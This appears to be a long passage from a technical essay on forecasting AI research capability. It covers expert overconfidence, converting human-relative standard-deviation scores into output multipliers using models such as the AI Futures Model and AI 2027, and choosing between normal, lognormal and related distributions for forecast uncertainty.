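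Relying on a single judge can also hide how much informed people disagree. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, about the effects of automating AI research. On several questions, their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

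If a judge's 80% intervals are the right width, about 80% of them will contain the true value. In practice the figure is usually lower, sometimes far lower.

One of the worst calibration results comes from company executives. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 of their stock market return forecasts for *Managerial Miscalibration*. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Many executives were forecasting the same returns, so one crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once, but even a generous allowance for that leaves the hit rate far below 80%.

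Scientists answering questions in their own fields did better. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked 79 specialists about rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and said how confident they were that the truth lay inside their range. Intervals at the 80% level contained the truth 68% of the time.

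With this method, the estimator has to stretch or shrink each range to a common confidence level. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that an AI's score is between 0.5 and 2.5. On a bell curve, the middle 60% extends 0.84 SDs to each side of the mean and the middle 80% extends 1.28, so the 80% range is 1.52 times as wide, or about 0 to 3.

The same arithmetic can correct for overconfidence. If a judge's 80% intervals contain the truth only 68% of the time, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the intervals should be about 1.3 times as wide. A range of 1 to 3 becomes 0.7 to 3.3. For someone as overconfident as the executives, the factor is 2.7 and the range becomes −0.7 to 4.7.

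Neither group was judging AIs, so nobody knows which correction suits people who do. O'Hagan also suspects that some studies exaggerate the problem. Researchers who write quiz questions may unconsciously pick facts with surprising answers, which a sensible range will often miss. That can't explain the executives' results, because they were forecasting the stock market. A factor of 1.3 seems a reasonable minimum for a judge with no track record, and a larger one is easy to defend for estimates about AIs that don't exist yet.

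In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, Park and Budescu reanalysed two earlier data sets and found that combining several people's ranges by simple methods, such as averaging, reduced the overconfidence of individual judges.

Making people write out a whole distribution doesn't seem to reduce their overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, had participants in 10 experiments predict things like the scores of American football games. Some also had to divide 100% among the possible ranges of outcomes. This usually made them more sure of their best guess, apparently because spreading out the probabilities reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make them less sure, as earlier research had suggested.

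One view is that the forms used in the earlier research may have distorted its results. When a form has a box for every outcome, people may feel obliged to put something in each, which makes their range look wider without changing what they believe. An estimator who turns a best guess into a careful distribution should therefore be wary of feeling more certain at the end, and should base the distribution's width on evidence about past errors.

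### Errors that more testers won't fix

The standard error of a test result reflects only chance variation in who took the test. Other errors are often larger, and some bias the score in a known direction. For those, the estimator should shift the center of the estimate as well as widen it.

Contamination, where a model has trained on the test's questions or very similar ones, makes its score too high. One participant in METR's survey expected some contamination, perhaps unintentional, even on a test with novel tasks, and compared it to teaching to the test. New, unpublished questions are the best protection.

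The AI's score is also inflated if the people who took the test are weaker than the reference population. If they average half an SD below it, with the same spread, the AI's score comes out half an SD too high. Very small groups also can't show how much people vary. For example, Anthropic set teams of AI agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0% for the weak supervisor's own performance to 100% for that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The gap is large, but two people are too few to show where the agents would rank among researchers.

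Poor prompting makes a model look less able than it is. On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 46% when given only the question and 60% when the prompt included the scoring guide the researchers used. Estimating a model's limits well takes several serious attempts at prompting, and even the best result may fall short of what the model can do.

The error that is hardest to reduce comes from the difference between the test and the real job. Anthropic regularly tests its models on speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic says the figure depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

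The correlation between test and job scores among people gives a rough idea of how much the difference between the test and the job matters. If both scores follow bell curves and their correlation is *r*, people who score *s* on the test average *r* × *s* at the job, with an SD of √(1 − *r*²) around that average. If *r* is 0.6, the AI that beat 45 of 50 people has an expected job score of 0.77 instead of 1.28, with an SD of 0.8 before sampling error is included. Including it barely changes the SD, and the 80% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.8. Testing 5,000 people instead of 50 would narrow that interval by less than 2%.

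Even this distribution is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the AI like a person with the same test result, and skills that correlate in people may not correlate in an AI.

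## Converting standard deviations into differences in output

A forecaster can use a score of 3 to work out how many people an AI outranks, but not how much more useful work it does than they do. To predict how fast AIs would advance research, the forecaster also needs the output multiplier *M*, which is the amount of useful work done at a given score divided by the amount done at the median person's score.

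Within the human range, *M* is the output of a person with the same score as the AI, divided by the median person's output. *M* differs a lot between kinds of work. If the median warehouse packer fills 100 boxes an hour and each SD adds 10, a packer at +3 SD fills 130, so *M* is 1.3. If each SD instead multiplied output by 1.5, the packer at +3 SD would fill about 340, and *M* would be about 3.4.

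### A constant factor per SD

The usual assumption in AI forecasting is the second kind, where every SD multiplies output by the same factor. If the factor is *g*, a person at score *s* produces *g*^*s* times the median, which is more convenient to write as

*M* = exp(*k* · *s*)

where *k* is the natural logarithm of *g*. At the median *s* is 0 and *M* is 1.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln *M* = *k* · *s*. People's scores follow a bell curve by construction, so ln *M* also follows one, with an SD of *k*, which means output is lognormal. Conversely, if people's output is lognormal, each SD must multiply output by the same factor. The exponential formula and lognormal human output are therefore the same assumption, which can be tested with data on people.

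One reason to expect lognormal output is that multiplying many random factors together tends to produce a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. Downey uses this explanation in *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs* to account for the spread of running speeds and chess ratings.

*Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on multi-step processes, traces the same idea in science to a 1957 paper by the physicist William Shockley. (Shockley later promoted eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* finds the roots of those views in this paper.) Shockley counted the publications of staff at research laboratories and found that the logarithms of the counts were roughly normal. He proposed that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, such as thinking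 of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up, and that a weakness in any of them limits output. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

Modest differences in each ability can produce a large spread in output. Suppose the eight abilities vary independently, each with an SD of about 15% (0.15 on the logarithmic scale). Variances add, so *k* is 0.15 × √8, or 0.42, and a person at +3 SD produces about 3.6 times the median.

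### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model assumes almost exactly that spread for research taste. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The 99.9th percentile is a score of 3.09, so

*k* = ln 3.7 / 3.09 = 0.42

and each SD multiplies taste by 1.53. A researcher at +1 has about 1.5 times the median's taste and one at +2 about 2.3 times. (The forecasters revised the 3.7 in 2026.)

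In this model, taste means value per experiment. The model calculates the company's research effort by multiplying taste by the rate at which the company runs experiments. The 3.7 therefore compares the value per experiment of two people's choices, excluding coding speed.

The distinction noticeably changes *k*. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey done for the model's predecessor, which was part of a project called AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing experiments. If the best person is 3.09 SDs above the median, the full 6.25 implies a factor of 1.81 per SD, and the 3.25 implies 1.46.

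Eight friends are a small sample for estimating a parameter, but better data are scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland also mention differences in salary, but pay is a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* points out that top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many manage teams. Its author knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

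To get from one person's multiplier to a company's, the AI Futures Model takes the unweighted average of the taste of the company's researchers. With a *k* of 0.42, the average is 1.09, slightly above the median, and the best of 1,000 researchers contributes only about 0.3% of the total. Critics object that leading researchers set the direction for everyone else, so their taste should count for more. The model's developers accept this and say they meant to change the averaging rule but ran out of time.

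Giving the best researchers more weight than a plain average does would reduce the benefit of automation. Under the plain average, replacing the whole staff with AIs as good as the best researcher raises the company's taste from 1.09 to 3.7, a factor of 3.4. If the best people already steer the company well enough to give it an effective taste of 2, the factor is only 1.85. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar adjustment in their earlier forecast, cutting the survey's 6.25 to about 2.5 because they thought a company with today's mix of staff already gets about half of the benefit.

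### The superintelligent AI researcher

The formula extrapolates when applied to an AI better than the best human. Under the AI Futures Project's December 2025 definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is three times as many SDs above the median as the company's best human researcher. If the best human is 3.09 SDs above the median, the AI is 9.27 SDs above it, and its taste is exp(0.42 × 9.27) ≈ 3.7³, or about 50 times the median.

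The SDs cancel out of this last figure. If the company had only 100 researchers, the best would be at +2.33 and the milestone would drop to a score of 7. But if the best still had 3.7 times the median's taste, the AI's taste would still be 3.7³ times the median's. Any error in the ratio between the best and the median grows when cubed. A ratio of 3.25 gives an AI with 34 times the median's taste, and 6.25 gives one with 244 times.

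Kokotajlo and Lifland had defined the milestone differently in April 2025. They required the AI's lead over the best researcher to be twice the best researcher's lead over the median "in log space", meaning in the logarithm of the value of their work:

ln *M*(AI) − ln *M*(best) = 2 × ln *M*(best)

This gives *M*(AI) = *M*(best)³ directly, with no mention of SDs. (The April version also required the AI to work 30 times as fast as people and run in 30 times as many copies, which are separate matters from its place on the scale.)

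When *M* = exp(*k* · *s*), the two definitions set the same threshold, because ln *M* is proportional to *s* and doubling a gap in one doubles it in the other. Otherwise they generally set different ones. Suppose taste rose linearly, by 0.87 times the median's taste per SD, which also puts the best researcher at 3.7 times the median. An AI at 9.27 SDs would meet the December definition with only 9 times the median's taste. To meet the April definition, it would need 50 times the median's taste, which would take a score of 57 SDs.

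Kokotajlo and Lifland explicitly assume a lognormal distribution but doubt that it fits the lower half of the staff. A company tries to hire only above some cutoff, so its weakest researchers are probably closer to the median than its strongest are, and salaries fit that pattern. A lognormal curve instead makes the ratio of the strongest to the median equal to the ratio of the median to the weakest, so the worst of 1,000 researchers would have only 27% of the median's taste. They did not address the problem for lack of time. It has little effect on forecasts of superhuman AIs, which depend on the upper half.

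### Is human output lognormal?

Researchers in management and psychology have argued for years about how job performance varies between people. For a long time most assumed it followed a bell curve, and some employers told supervisors to fit their ratings to one.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged this with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The largest group was 490,185 researchers in 54 fields who had published at least once in their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. For each sample, they compared the fit of a bell curve with that of a power law, which has a far heavier upper tail. The power law fitted better in all 54 research fields, all 42 samples of entertainers and 31 of 42 samples of politicians.

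The bell curve fits badly at the top. The table gives the number of people more than 3 SDs above the average in three samples. These are SDs of the raw counts, not of human-relative scores. The lognormal column is calculated from the averages and SDs that O'Boyle and Aguinis published.

| Sample | People | Bell curve predicts | Lognormal predicts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture researchers, by articles | 25,006 | 35 | 449 | 460 |
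| Grammy nominees, by nominations | 3,313 | 5 | 59 | 64 |
| Members of the US House, by terms | 8,976 | 13 | 168 | 173 |

Lognormal curves fit very well here, but O'Boyle and Aguinis never tried them. They compared the power law only with the bell curve, which was easy to beat, since the one fitted to the agriculture researchers implies that 23% of them published fewer than zero articles. According to *Leaky Pipelines*, such studies often fail to compare power laws carefully with lognormals. But the table doesn't establish that output is lognormal either. An exponential curve, whose tail shrinks by a constant proportion for each extra unit of output, predicts 458, 61 and 164 from the same averages and SDs.

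Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may come from the measures used. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the shape of the job performance distribution, including that it reflects behaviour and combines many behaviours. A key part of their case, according to Marritt in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, is that a sample containing only the upper tail of a bell curve looks heavily skewed even though the population isn't. For example, among people more than 2 SDs above the mean, half are within 0.3 SD of that cutoff, while the top 1% of the group are at least 1.5 SDs beyond it.

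The criticism applies to the journal data, which leave out everyone who never published in a leading journal. Publication counts over nine and a half years also mix people active throughout with people active for one year, which widens the spread for reasons unrelated to ability.

The criticism has less force for AI forecasts. When the reference population is the staff of a selective company, the skew from selection is a real feature of that population. Forecasters are also interested in results, whereas Beck and colleagues are concerned with behaviour. Two programmers can behave similarly at work even if one produces code worth several times as much as the other's.

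### Seven shapes compared

Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), compared seven distribution shapes instead of two. Using 229 samples with about 625,000 people in total, they tested the shapes in pairs to see which made the data more probable. When several shapes remained, they chose the one with fewer parameters, and then the one that can take fewer forms.

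Three-quarters of the samples had what they call an exponential tail, meaning either a plain exponential curve or a power law with an exponential cutoff at the top. Only 5.7% were lognormal and 2.2% pure power law. They attribute exponential tails to people accumulating results at different but steady rates, lognormal output to past success making later success larger, and pure power laws to a few people having huge, unpredictable jumps in output.

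For researchers, the apparent evidence against the exponential formula depends heavily on the tie-breaks. The fit tests alone produced a clear winner in only 13 of the 54 research fields. The lognormal won nine of those, including mathematics and statistics, while the power law with a cutoff won three and the pure power law one. The tie-breaks then gave another 31 fields, including computer science, to the power law with a cutoff. They work against the lognormal, which counts as a flexible shape and so loses ties to less flexible ones.

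Joo and colleagues defend their last tie-break rule with simulations on data of known shape. The full procedure found the right shape 91% of the time, against 58% without that rule. This is a fair defence of the method, but in most research fields the real data fitted more than one shape about equally well.

The case against a pure power law is stronger. Zener (1970) examined publication counts collected by Alfred Lotka, after whom the best-known power law for scientific papers is named, and found that they fall rapidly away from the power-law line among the most prolific authors. An extreme power law also seems to describe a research staff poorly. In one example from Joo and colleagues, the top 10% of 1,000 people produce 99.5% of all output, and the best person produces more than seven times as much as the second best. With the AI Futures Model's *k*, by contrast, the top 10% of researchers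 have about 20% of the total taste.

### What the shape does to a score of 9

Each shape of human output gives its own conversion from *s* to *M*. For a power law in which the share of people producing more than *x* falls as *x*^−*a*, it is

*M* = (0.5 / (1 − Φ(*s*)))^(1/*a*)

The table compares four shapes, all set so that a researcher at +3.09 standard deviations has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. For the power law, this requires an *a* of 4.75, which gives a much thinner tail than in the example above.

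| Score | Straight line | Exponential tail | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3.09 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 13 | 68 |
| 9.27 | 9.1 | 21 | 51 | 14,000 |
| Score needed for 51 times the median | 57 | 15 | 9.3 | 5.8 |

Under a power law, each additional SD multiplies taste by a larger factor: 1.3 from 0 to 1, 2.2 from 3 to 4 and about 6 from 8 to 9. A forecast that AIs gain SDs steadily would then imply that their usefulness grows faster and faster, even on a logarithmic scale. An AI would have 51 times the median taste at a score of 5.8, well below the score at which it would qualify as superintelligent under the December definition.

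The exponential tail is more troubling for a forecaster because nobody could distinguish it from the lognormal by studying people. The two agree to within about 2% up to the best of 1,000 researchers, but they differ by a factor of 2.4 at 9.27 standard deviations.

A survey by the AI Futures Model's developers provides evidence on this choice. They used 12 people's answers to compare the growth in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the top researcher with the growth per SD from the median to the top researcher. If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio of the first to the second is 1. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 assuming the best of 100.

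With 1,000 researchers and growth measured in logarithms, the table's straight line would give a ratio of 0.73 and the power law 1.27, so the survey answers fit the two middle columns better. If the ratio instead compares the factors per SD, the figures are 0.89 and 1.12, and a dozen people's impressions are weak evidence against either. The exponential tail gives 1.01 or 1.02, which a survey this small could not distinguish from 1.

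All of this evidence is limited to the human range. Nobody knows whether a researcher 9 SDs above the median would find ideas 50 times as good, and no sample of people could settle it. The model's developers defend the exponential only as a good approximation around the human range, and they add limits that make taste grow more slowly at high scores. An estimator who needs *M* for an AI at +2 SDs can reasonably use the exponential formula and put all the uncertainty into *k*. At +9 SDs, the choice of curve matters more than *k*. Changing the best researcher's multiplier from 3.25 to 6.25 changes the lognormal estimate sevenfold, while the curves in the table, which all use the same multiplier for the best researcher, give estimates from 9 to 14,000.

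## Choosing between a normal and a lognormal distribution

An 80% interval gives only the 10th and 90th percentiles of an estimator's belief. To use the interval in a forecast, the estimator also has to decide how likely the values between them are and how far outside them the truth could be. The usual choices are a normal or a lognormal distribution. Evidence on how output varies among people doesn't determine which one to use, because the distribution describes a belief about one quantity.

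### Errors that add and errors that multiply

A normal distribution suits a quantity that can be negative and whose errors add, while a lognormal suits one that must be positive and whose errors multiply.

A normal distribution suits human-relative scores. These scores can be negative, because 0 marks the median person and many AIs fall below it. Their errors also add, so a test group that is half an SD too weak raises the AI's score by half an SD, whether the true score is −1 or 3. Sums of many independent effects tend towards a normal distribution, and the blog post *Lognormality Revisited* (2015) points out that this holds whatever the distributions of the separate effects.

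A lognormal suits both output multipliers and slopes, where a slope is the number of SDs an AI gains for each tenfold increase in effective compute. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 was about 1 SD better than GPT-3.5 on exams and had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, or 1 to 1.5 tenfold increases. Dividing the gain by the number of increases gives a slope between 0.67 and 1. Applying that slope to a profession requires another multiplication if an SD of professional ability differs from an SD on the exams. An error in any of these inputs changes the slope by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of SDs. *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) makes the same distinction between additive and multiplicative effects for variation in nature.

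Suppose the exam gain could be off by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, the number of tenfold increases by 1.3, and the step from exams to professional work by 2, each with 80% confidence. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the squares of their logarithms add, and the slope could be off by a factor of

exp(√(ln² 1.6 + ln² 1.3 + ln² 2)) = 2.4

Around a best guess of 1.22, that gives an 80% interval of about 0.5 to 3.

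The central limit theorem gives little support for a lognormal here, because there are only three errors and the last accounts for over 60% of the variance. The better reasons for using one are that the slope can't be negative and that the estimator is unsure of it in percentage terms.

A lognormal distribution allows only positive values, so it doesn't suit a quantity that could be negative. Effective compute is defined by performance, so an AI with ten times as much should be better on whatever measure the definition uses, but it could be worse at some other skill. For example, training a model heavily on code might harm its prose, and a lognormal distribution over the change in its writing ability would wrongly rule that out.

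Some estimates of positive quantities have errors that add. Suppose an older model scores 1.3 on a test and a newer one scores 2.3, each with an independent standard error of 0.24. The measured gain is 1, with a standard error of 0.34. A normal distribution describes the error in that measurement, even if the person making the estimate is certain that the newer model is better.

### One belief on two scales

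A normal belief about a score is often the same belief as a lognormal one about output. Under the exponential formula, ln *M* is just *k* times *s*, and multiplying a normal quantity by a constant leaves it normal. A belief about *s* with mean *m* and standard deviation *d* therefore becomes a lognormal belief about *M* with median exp(*k* · *m*) and a log-SD of *k* · *d*. (The log-SD is the SD of the quantity's natural logarithm.)

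If an AI's score has an 80% interval of 1 to 3, centred on 2, and *k* is 0.42, as in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, then the output multiplier has a median of 2.3 and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 3.5. Both ends of the score interval are 1 point from the median, while both ends of the output interval differ from the median by a factor of about 1.5. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about the shape of the distribution may therefore just be using different scales.

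The equivalence requires a known *k*, because the product of two uncertain quantities is generally not normal even if each of them is. It also means that an estimator can't apply the rule for positive quantities to both scales. If a gain in SDs is lognormal, the factor by which it raises output is the exponential of a lognormal, which is more skewed than a lognormal. If instead the factor is lognormal, the gain in SDs is normal and could be negative.

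The estimator should choose the distribution's shape on one scale and calculate its shape on the other from that. For a gain from extra effective compute, the natural scale is SDs, because the estimator has a reason to rule out negative values on that scale.

### Fitting a curve to an 80% interval

Call the ends of the interval q10 and q90. On a normal curve they are 2.563 SDs apart, which leads to these formulas:

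| | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | (q10 + q90) / 2 | √(q10 · q90) |
| Spread | SD = (q90 − q10) / 2.563 | log-SD = ln(q90 / q10) / 2.563 |
| Mean | same as the median | median × exp(log-SD² / 2) |

The divisor changes from 2.563 to 3.290 for an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and to 2.073 for one from the 15th to the 85th.

An estimator who also gives a median can use it to check the shape of the distribution. A normal fits if the median is close to the midpoint of the interval, and a lognormal fits if it is close to the geometric mean of the endpoints, √(q10 · q90). Vivarium Research's documentation for health simulations applies the same test to published estimates. If a lognormal produced the interval and the published value is its median, any gap between that value and the geometric mean should be due to rounding.

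Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a lognormal for its "slowdown factor", which is how many times as much text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal statistical predictor, to tell AI writing from human writing. Epoch AI polled its own staff and chose a distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290. The square root of 9.84 × 290 is 53.4, which is close to the median, as expected for a lognormal.

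A normal curve through the same two endpoints would be centred on 150 and would put 13% of its probability below zero, where the factor has no meaning. The lognormal avoids this problem, but its mean is about 200, nearly four times its median, so any average over this input depends heavily on the upper tail of a staff poll.

When fitting a lognormal to raw data instead of an interval, the estimator should take logarithms first and then calculate the mean and SD. Oracle's *Probability Distribution Descriptions for Strategic Modeling Simulations* warns that calculating the mean and SD first and then taking their logarithms gives the wrong lognormal.

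### The gain from ten times the compute

Suppose an estimator gives an 80% interval of 0.5 to 3 SDs for an AI's gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute. The example is invented, though the range is close to what Greenblatt's evidence might suggest. A normal and a lognormal distribution fitted to this interval agree at its ends but differ almost everywhere else.

| Gain in SDs | Lognormal | Normal |
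|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Median | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| 1st percentile | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| 99th percentile | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Chance of a gain below 0 | none | 3.6% |
| Chance of a gain above 4 | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The medians differ because the normal's median is the arithmetic midpoint of 0.5 and 3, which is 1.75, while the lognormal's is the midpoint by ratio, 1.22, which is 2.45 times 0.5 and goes into 3 the same number of times. A best guess nearer 1.2 than 1.75 favours the lognormal. Greenblatt's is 1.2, with what he calls "huge error bars". The figures behind his estimate are also skewed upward. The lowest is a gain of 0.5 SD on the SAT, while a comparison of human brain size with IQ gives as much as 6 SDs per tenfold increase.

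The lognormal's mean is higher than its median because it treats errors of the same ratio in each direction as equally likely, and doubling a value adds twice as much as halving it takes away. If the median gain of 1.22 is wrong by a factor of two, the gain is either 0.61 or 2.45, which average 1.53. Over the whole curve, the same effect leaves only a 36% chance that the gain exceeds its mean. The normal treats errors of the same size in each direction as equally likely, so they cancel out and its mean equals its median.

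The lognormal gives a 1% chance of a gain above 6.2 SDs, which would take a median professional past everyone in a field of 2 million. An estimator who finds that absurd has reason to revise the interval or cut off the tail. The normal gives a 3.6% chance that a better-trained AI would be worse. Even this small chance causes trouble when someone divides by the gain.

The number of tenfold increases in compute needed to gain one SD is 1 divided by the slope. If the slope has a lognormal distribution, this number does too, with a median of 0.82 and an 80% interval of 0.33 to 2. If the slope has a normal distribution, 3.6% of simulations give a negative amount of extra compute, and those with a slope just above zero give an almost unlimited amount.

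Few other distributions keep their shape under division as the lognormal does. Thomas Kwa's model for METR gives its inputs triangular distributions, which rise linearly from a minimum to a peak, then fall linearly to a maximum. One input is how much software efficiency must grow for AIs to go from automating 50% of AI research tasks to automating 73%. Kwa puts the natural logarithm of that growth between 1.5 and 4.2, or roughly 4-fold to 67-fold growth. But the equations use the reciprocal of the logarithm, which Kwa notes is no longer triangular.

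The choice matters much less for a narrow interval. For a gain between 1 and 1.5, the 99th percentile is 1.77 on the lognormal and 1.70 on the normal. For quantities with a single bound, *Continuous Distributions*, a guide to AIMMS's modelling software, suggests first checking whether a normal is accurate enough. It suggests considering a lognormal if the most likely value is near the bound but not at it. In the example, the most likely value is 0.75 and the bound is 0, so the lognormal is a sensible choice.

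Some critics think that forecasters use lognormals too readily. A wide lognormal puts a surprising amount of probability on values close to zero, which for a doubling time means extremely fast progress. One doubling time in the AI 2027 timelines forecast had an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. The lognormal fitted to that interval gives a 1% chance that doubling takes less than three and a half days. An inverse Gaussian, another skewed distribution for positive quantities, with the same mean and variance has an almost identical 80% interval of 0.44 to 18.7 months, but it gives only about a 0.1% chance of doubling that quickly.

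The critics are right mainly about very wide intervals. In the running example, the lognormal's 1st percentile is a gain of 0.24 SD, which is disappointing but believable. Anyone fitting a lognormal should check whether they believe its 1st percentile as well as its 99th.

### Several scenarios and a lump at zero

Sometimes the estimator's uncertainty is mostly about which of several stories is true. Kokotajlo and Lifland faced this in their AI 2027 takeoff forecast. They wanted to know how long it would take to get from a "superhuman coder", which can do the coding of a company's best engineer, to a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the whole job of its best researcher. For this step they imagined that humans do all the research on a fixed supply of hardware. They considered four cases:

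| Case | Probability | Years needed (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly | 15% | 0 |
| It lacks some skills, and teaching them takes no more compute than the coder did | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| It lacks some skills, and teaching them takes more compute | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |
| Closing the gap takes new science | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |

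A lognormal can't represent the first row because it assigns no probability to zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assigned a 15% chance to 0 years and used a lognormal around 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10, for the remaining 85%.

That lognormal is an approximation to the last three rows. Using a lognormal for each row and combining them exactly gives a median of 3.9 years and an 80% interval of about 1.4 to 12.7 years. The single lognormal has the right median but gives somewhat too little probability to the step taking more than a decade.

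The interval of 1.5 to 10 also applies only if the step takes any time. If a share *w* of the probability is at zero, percentile *p* of the whole distribution is the lognormal's percentile (*p* − *w*)/(1 − *w*), or zero if *p* is below *w*. With *w* = 0.15, the overall median is the lognormal's 41st percentile, or 3.3 years, and the overall 80% interval runs from 0 to about 9.3 years. To simulate the distribution, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 in each run, records zero years if the number is below 0.15, and otherwise draws from the lognormal.

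Limits on a forecast can also create lumps in its distribution that a smooth curve would hide. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead adjusted the model's predictions of the time between full automation of coding and AIs that match top experts at virtually everything. Each simulation got a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal chances, to allow for AIs speeding up hardware production. A quarter of simulations also got a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown delays. A simulation that would have taken 12 years is equally likely to end up at 2, 5, 10 or 12, so the results have spikes at the limits.

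### A lognormal in an exponent

The later stages of the AI 2027 forecast show how a modest-looking lognormal can lead to far more extreme estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about 10 years of research would have accumulated by the time AIs matched a company's median researcher. Humans would need another 5 years to build AIs that matched its best researcher, with a lognormal 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Reaching a superintelligent AI researcher would then take twice as many doublings of the accumulated research as the previous step.

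At the median, research grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step requires twice as many doublings, so research grows by a further factor of 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. Replacing the 5 years added in the first step with 1 and 25 gives 2.3 and 394 years for the second, close to the forecast's range of 2.3 to 380. The result is no longer lognormal, because a lognormal's median would be the geometric mean of the ends of that range, about 30 years, and the median here is 19.

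The next step, to superintelligence at every cognitive task, puts a second uncertain number in the exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this step takes 1.5 more jumps of the same kind, with a lognormal 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. At the median inputs, each jump multiplies accumulated research by 2.25, and 1.5 jumps take about 80 years, while 7.5 jumps take nearly 15,000 years. If matching the best researcher had taken 25 years instead of 5, each jump would multiply accumulated research by 12, and 7.5 jumps would take about 60 billion years.

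Their simulation gave a median of 95 years and an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000. They think the upper end is probably too high, though they can imagine progress slowing that much if humans had to manage without more training compute. (With AIs doing the research, their median for this step is only about two months.)

The median is still usable, but the mean isn't, because the exponential of a lognormal has an infinite mean. A simulated average depends almost entirely on the few largest draws and keeps growing as the simulation runs longer. A forecaster who builds such a model should report percentiles and check the extreme inputs by hand. The same problem arises, more mildly, when someone converts a lognormal gain in SDs into an output multiplier.

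### Skewed forecasts and heavier tails

Three stated percentiles often fit neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution. In *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance that AIs would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Measured from the start of 2026, these dates are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. A normal distribution fitted to the 10% and 90% points has a median of 30 years and gives a 9% chance that full automation happened before 2026. A lognormal fitted to the same points has a median of 9.4 years, which is closer to Lifland's median but still about three years later.

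A shifted lognormal can match all three numbers. It is an ordinary lognormal plus a constant, which Oracle's guide calls the location, and the quantity can't fall below that constant. For percentiles with a longer upper side, the constant is

*c* = (q10 · q90 − q50²) / (q10 + q90 − 2 · q50)

The estimator subtracts *c* from the three percentiles, fits a lognormal and adds *c* back. For Lifland's forecast *c* is 0.97 years, so the fitted curve gives no chance of full coding automation before late December 2026. That cutoff comes from making the curve pass through his three percentiles, not from anything he said.

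The shifted lognormal is most useful when the quantity has a true minimum. Epoch AI's slowdown factor, for example, can't be below 1, because a human judge can't need less text than an ideal predictor. The plain lognormal gives values below 1 a probability of 0.7%. Shifting it by 1 removes that probability and barely changes the rest of the distribution.

If there is no natural floor, drawing a curve directly through the percentiles is safer. One simple way is to use a different log-SD on each side of the median. For Lifland's numbers, the log-SD is ln(6.5/1.5)/1.282 = 1.14 below the median and ln(59/6.5)/1.282 = 1.72 above it. A simulated date is then 6.5 · exp(1.14*z*) if *z* is negative and 6.5 · exp(1.72*z*) if it is positive, where *z* is drawn from a standard normal. This reproduces all three percentiles without adding an arbitrary earliest date.

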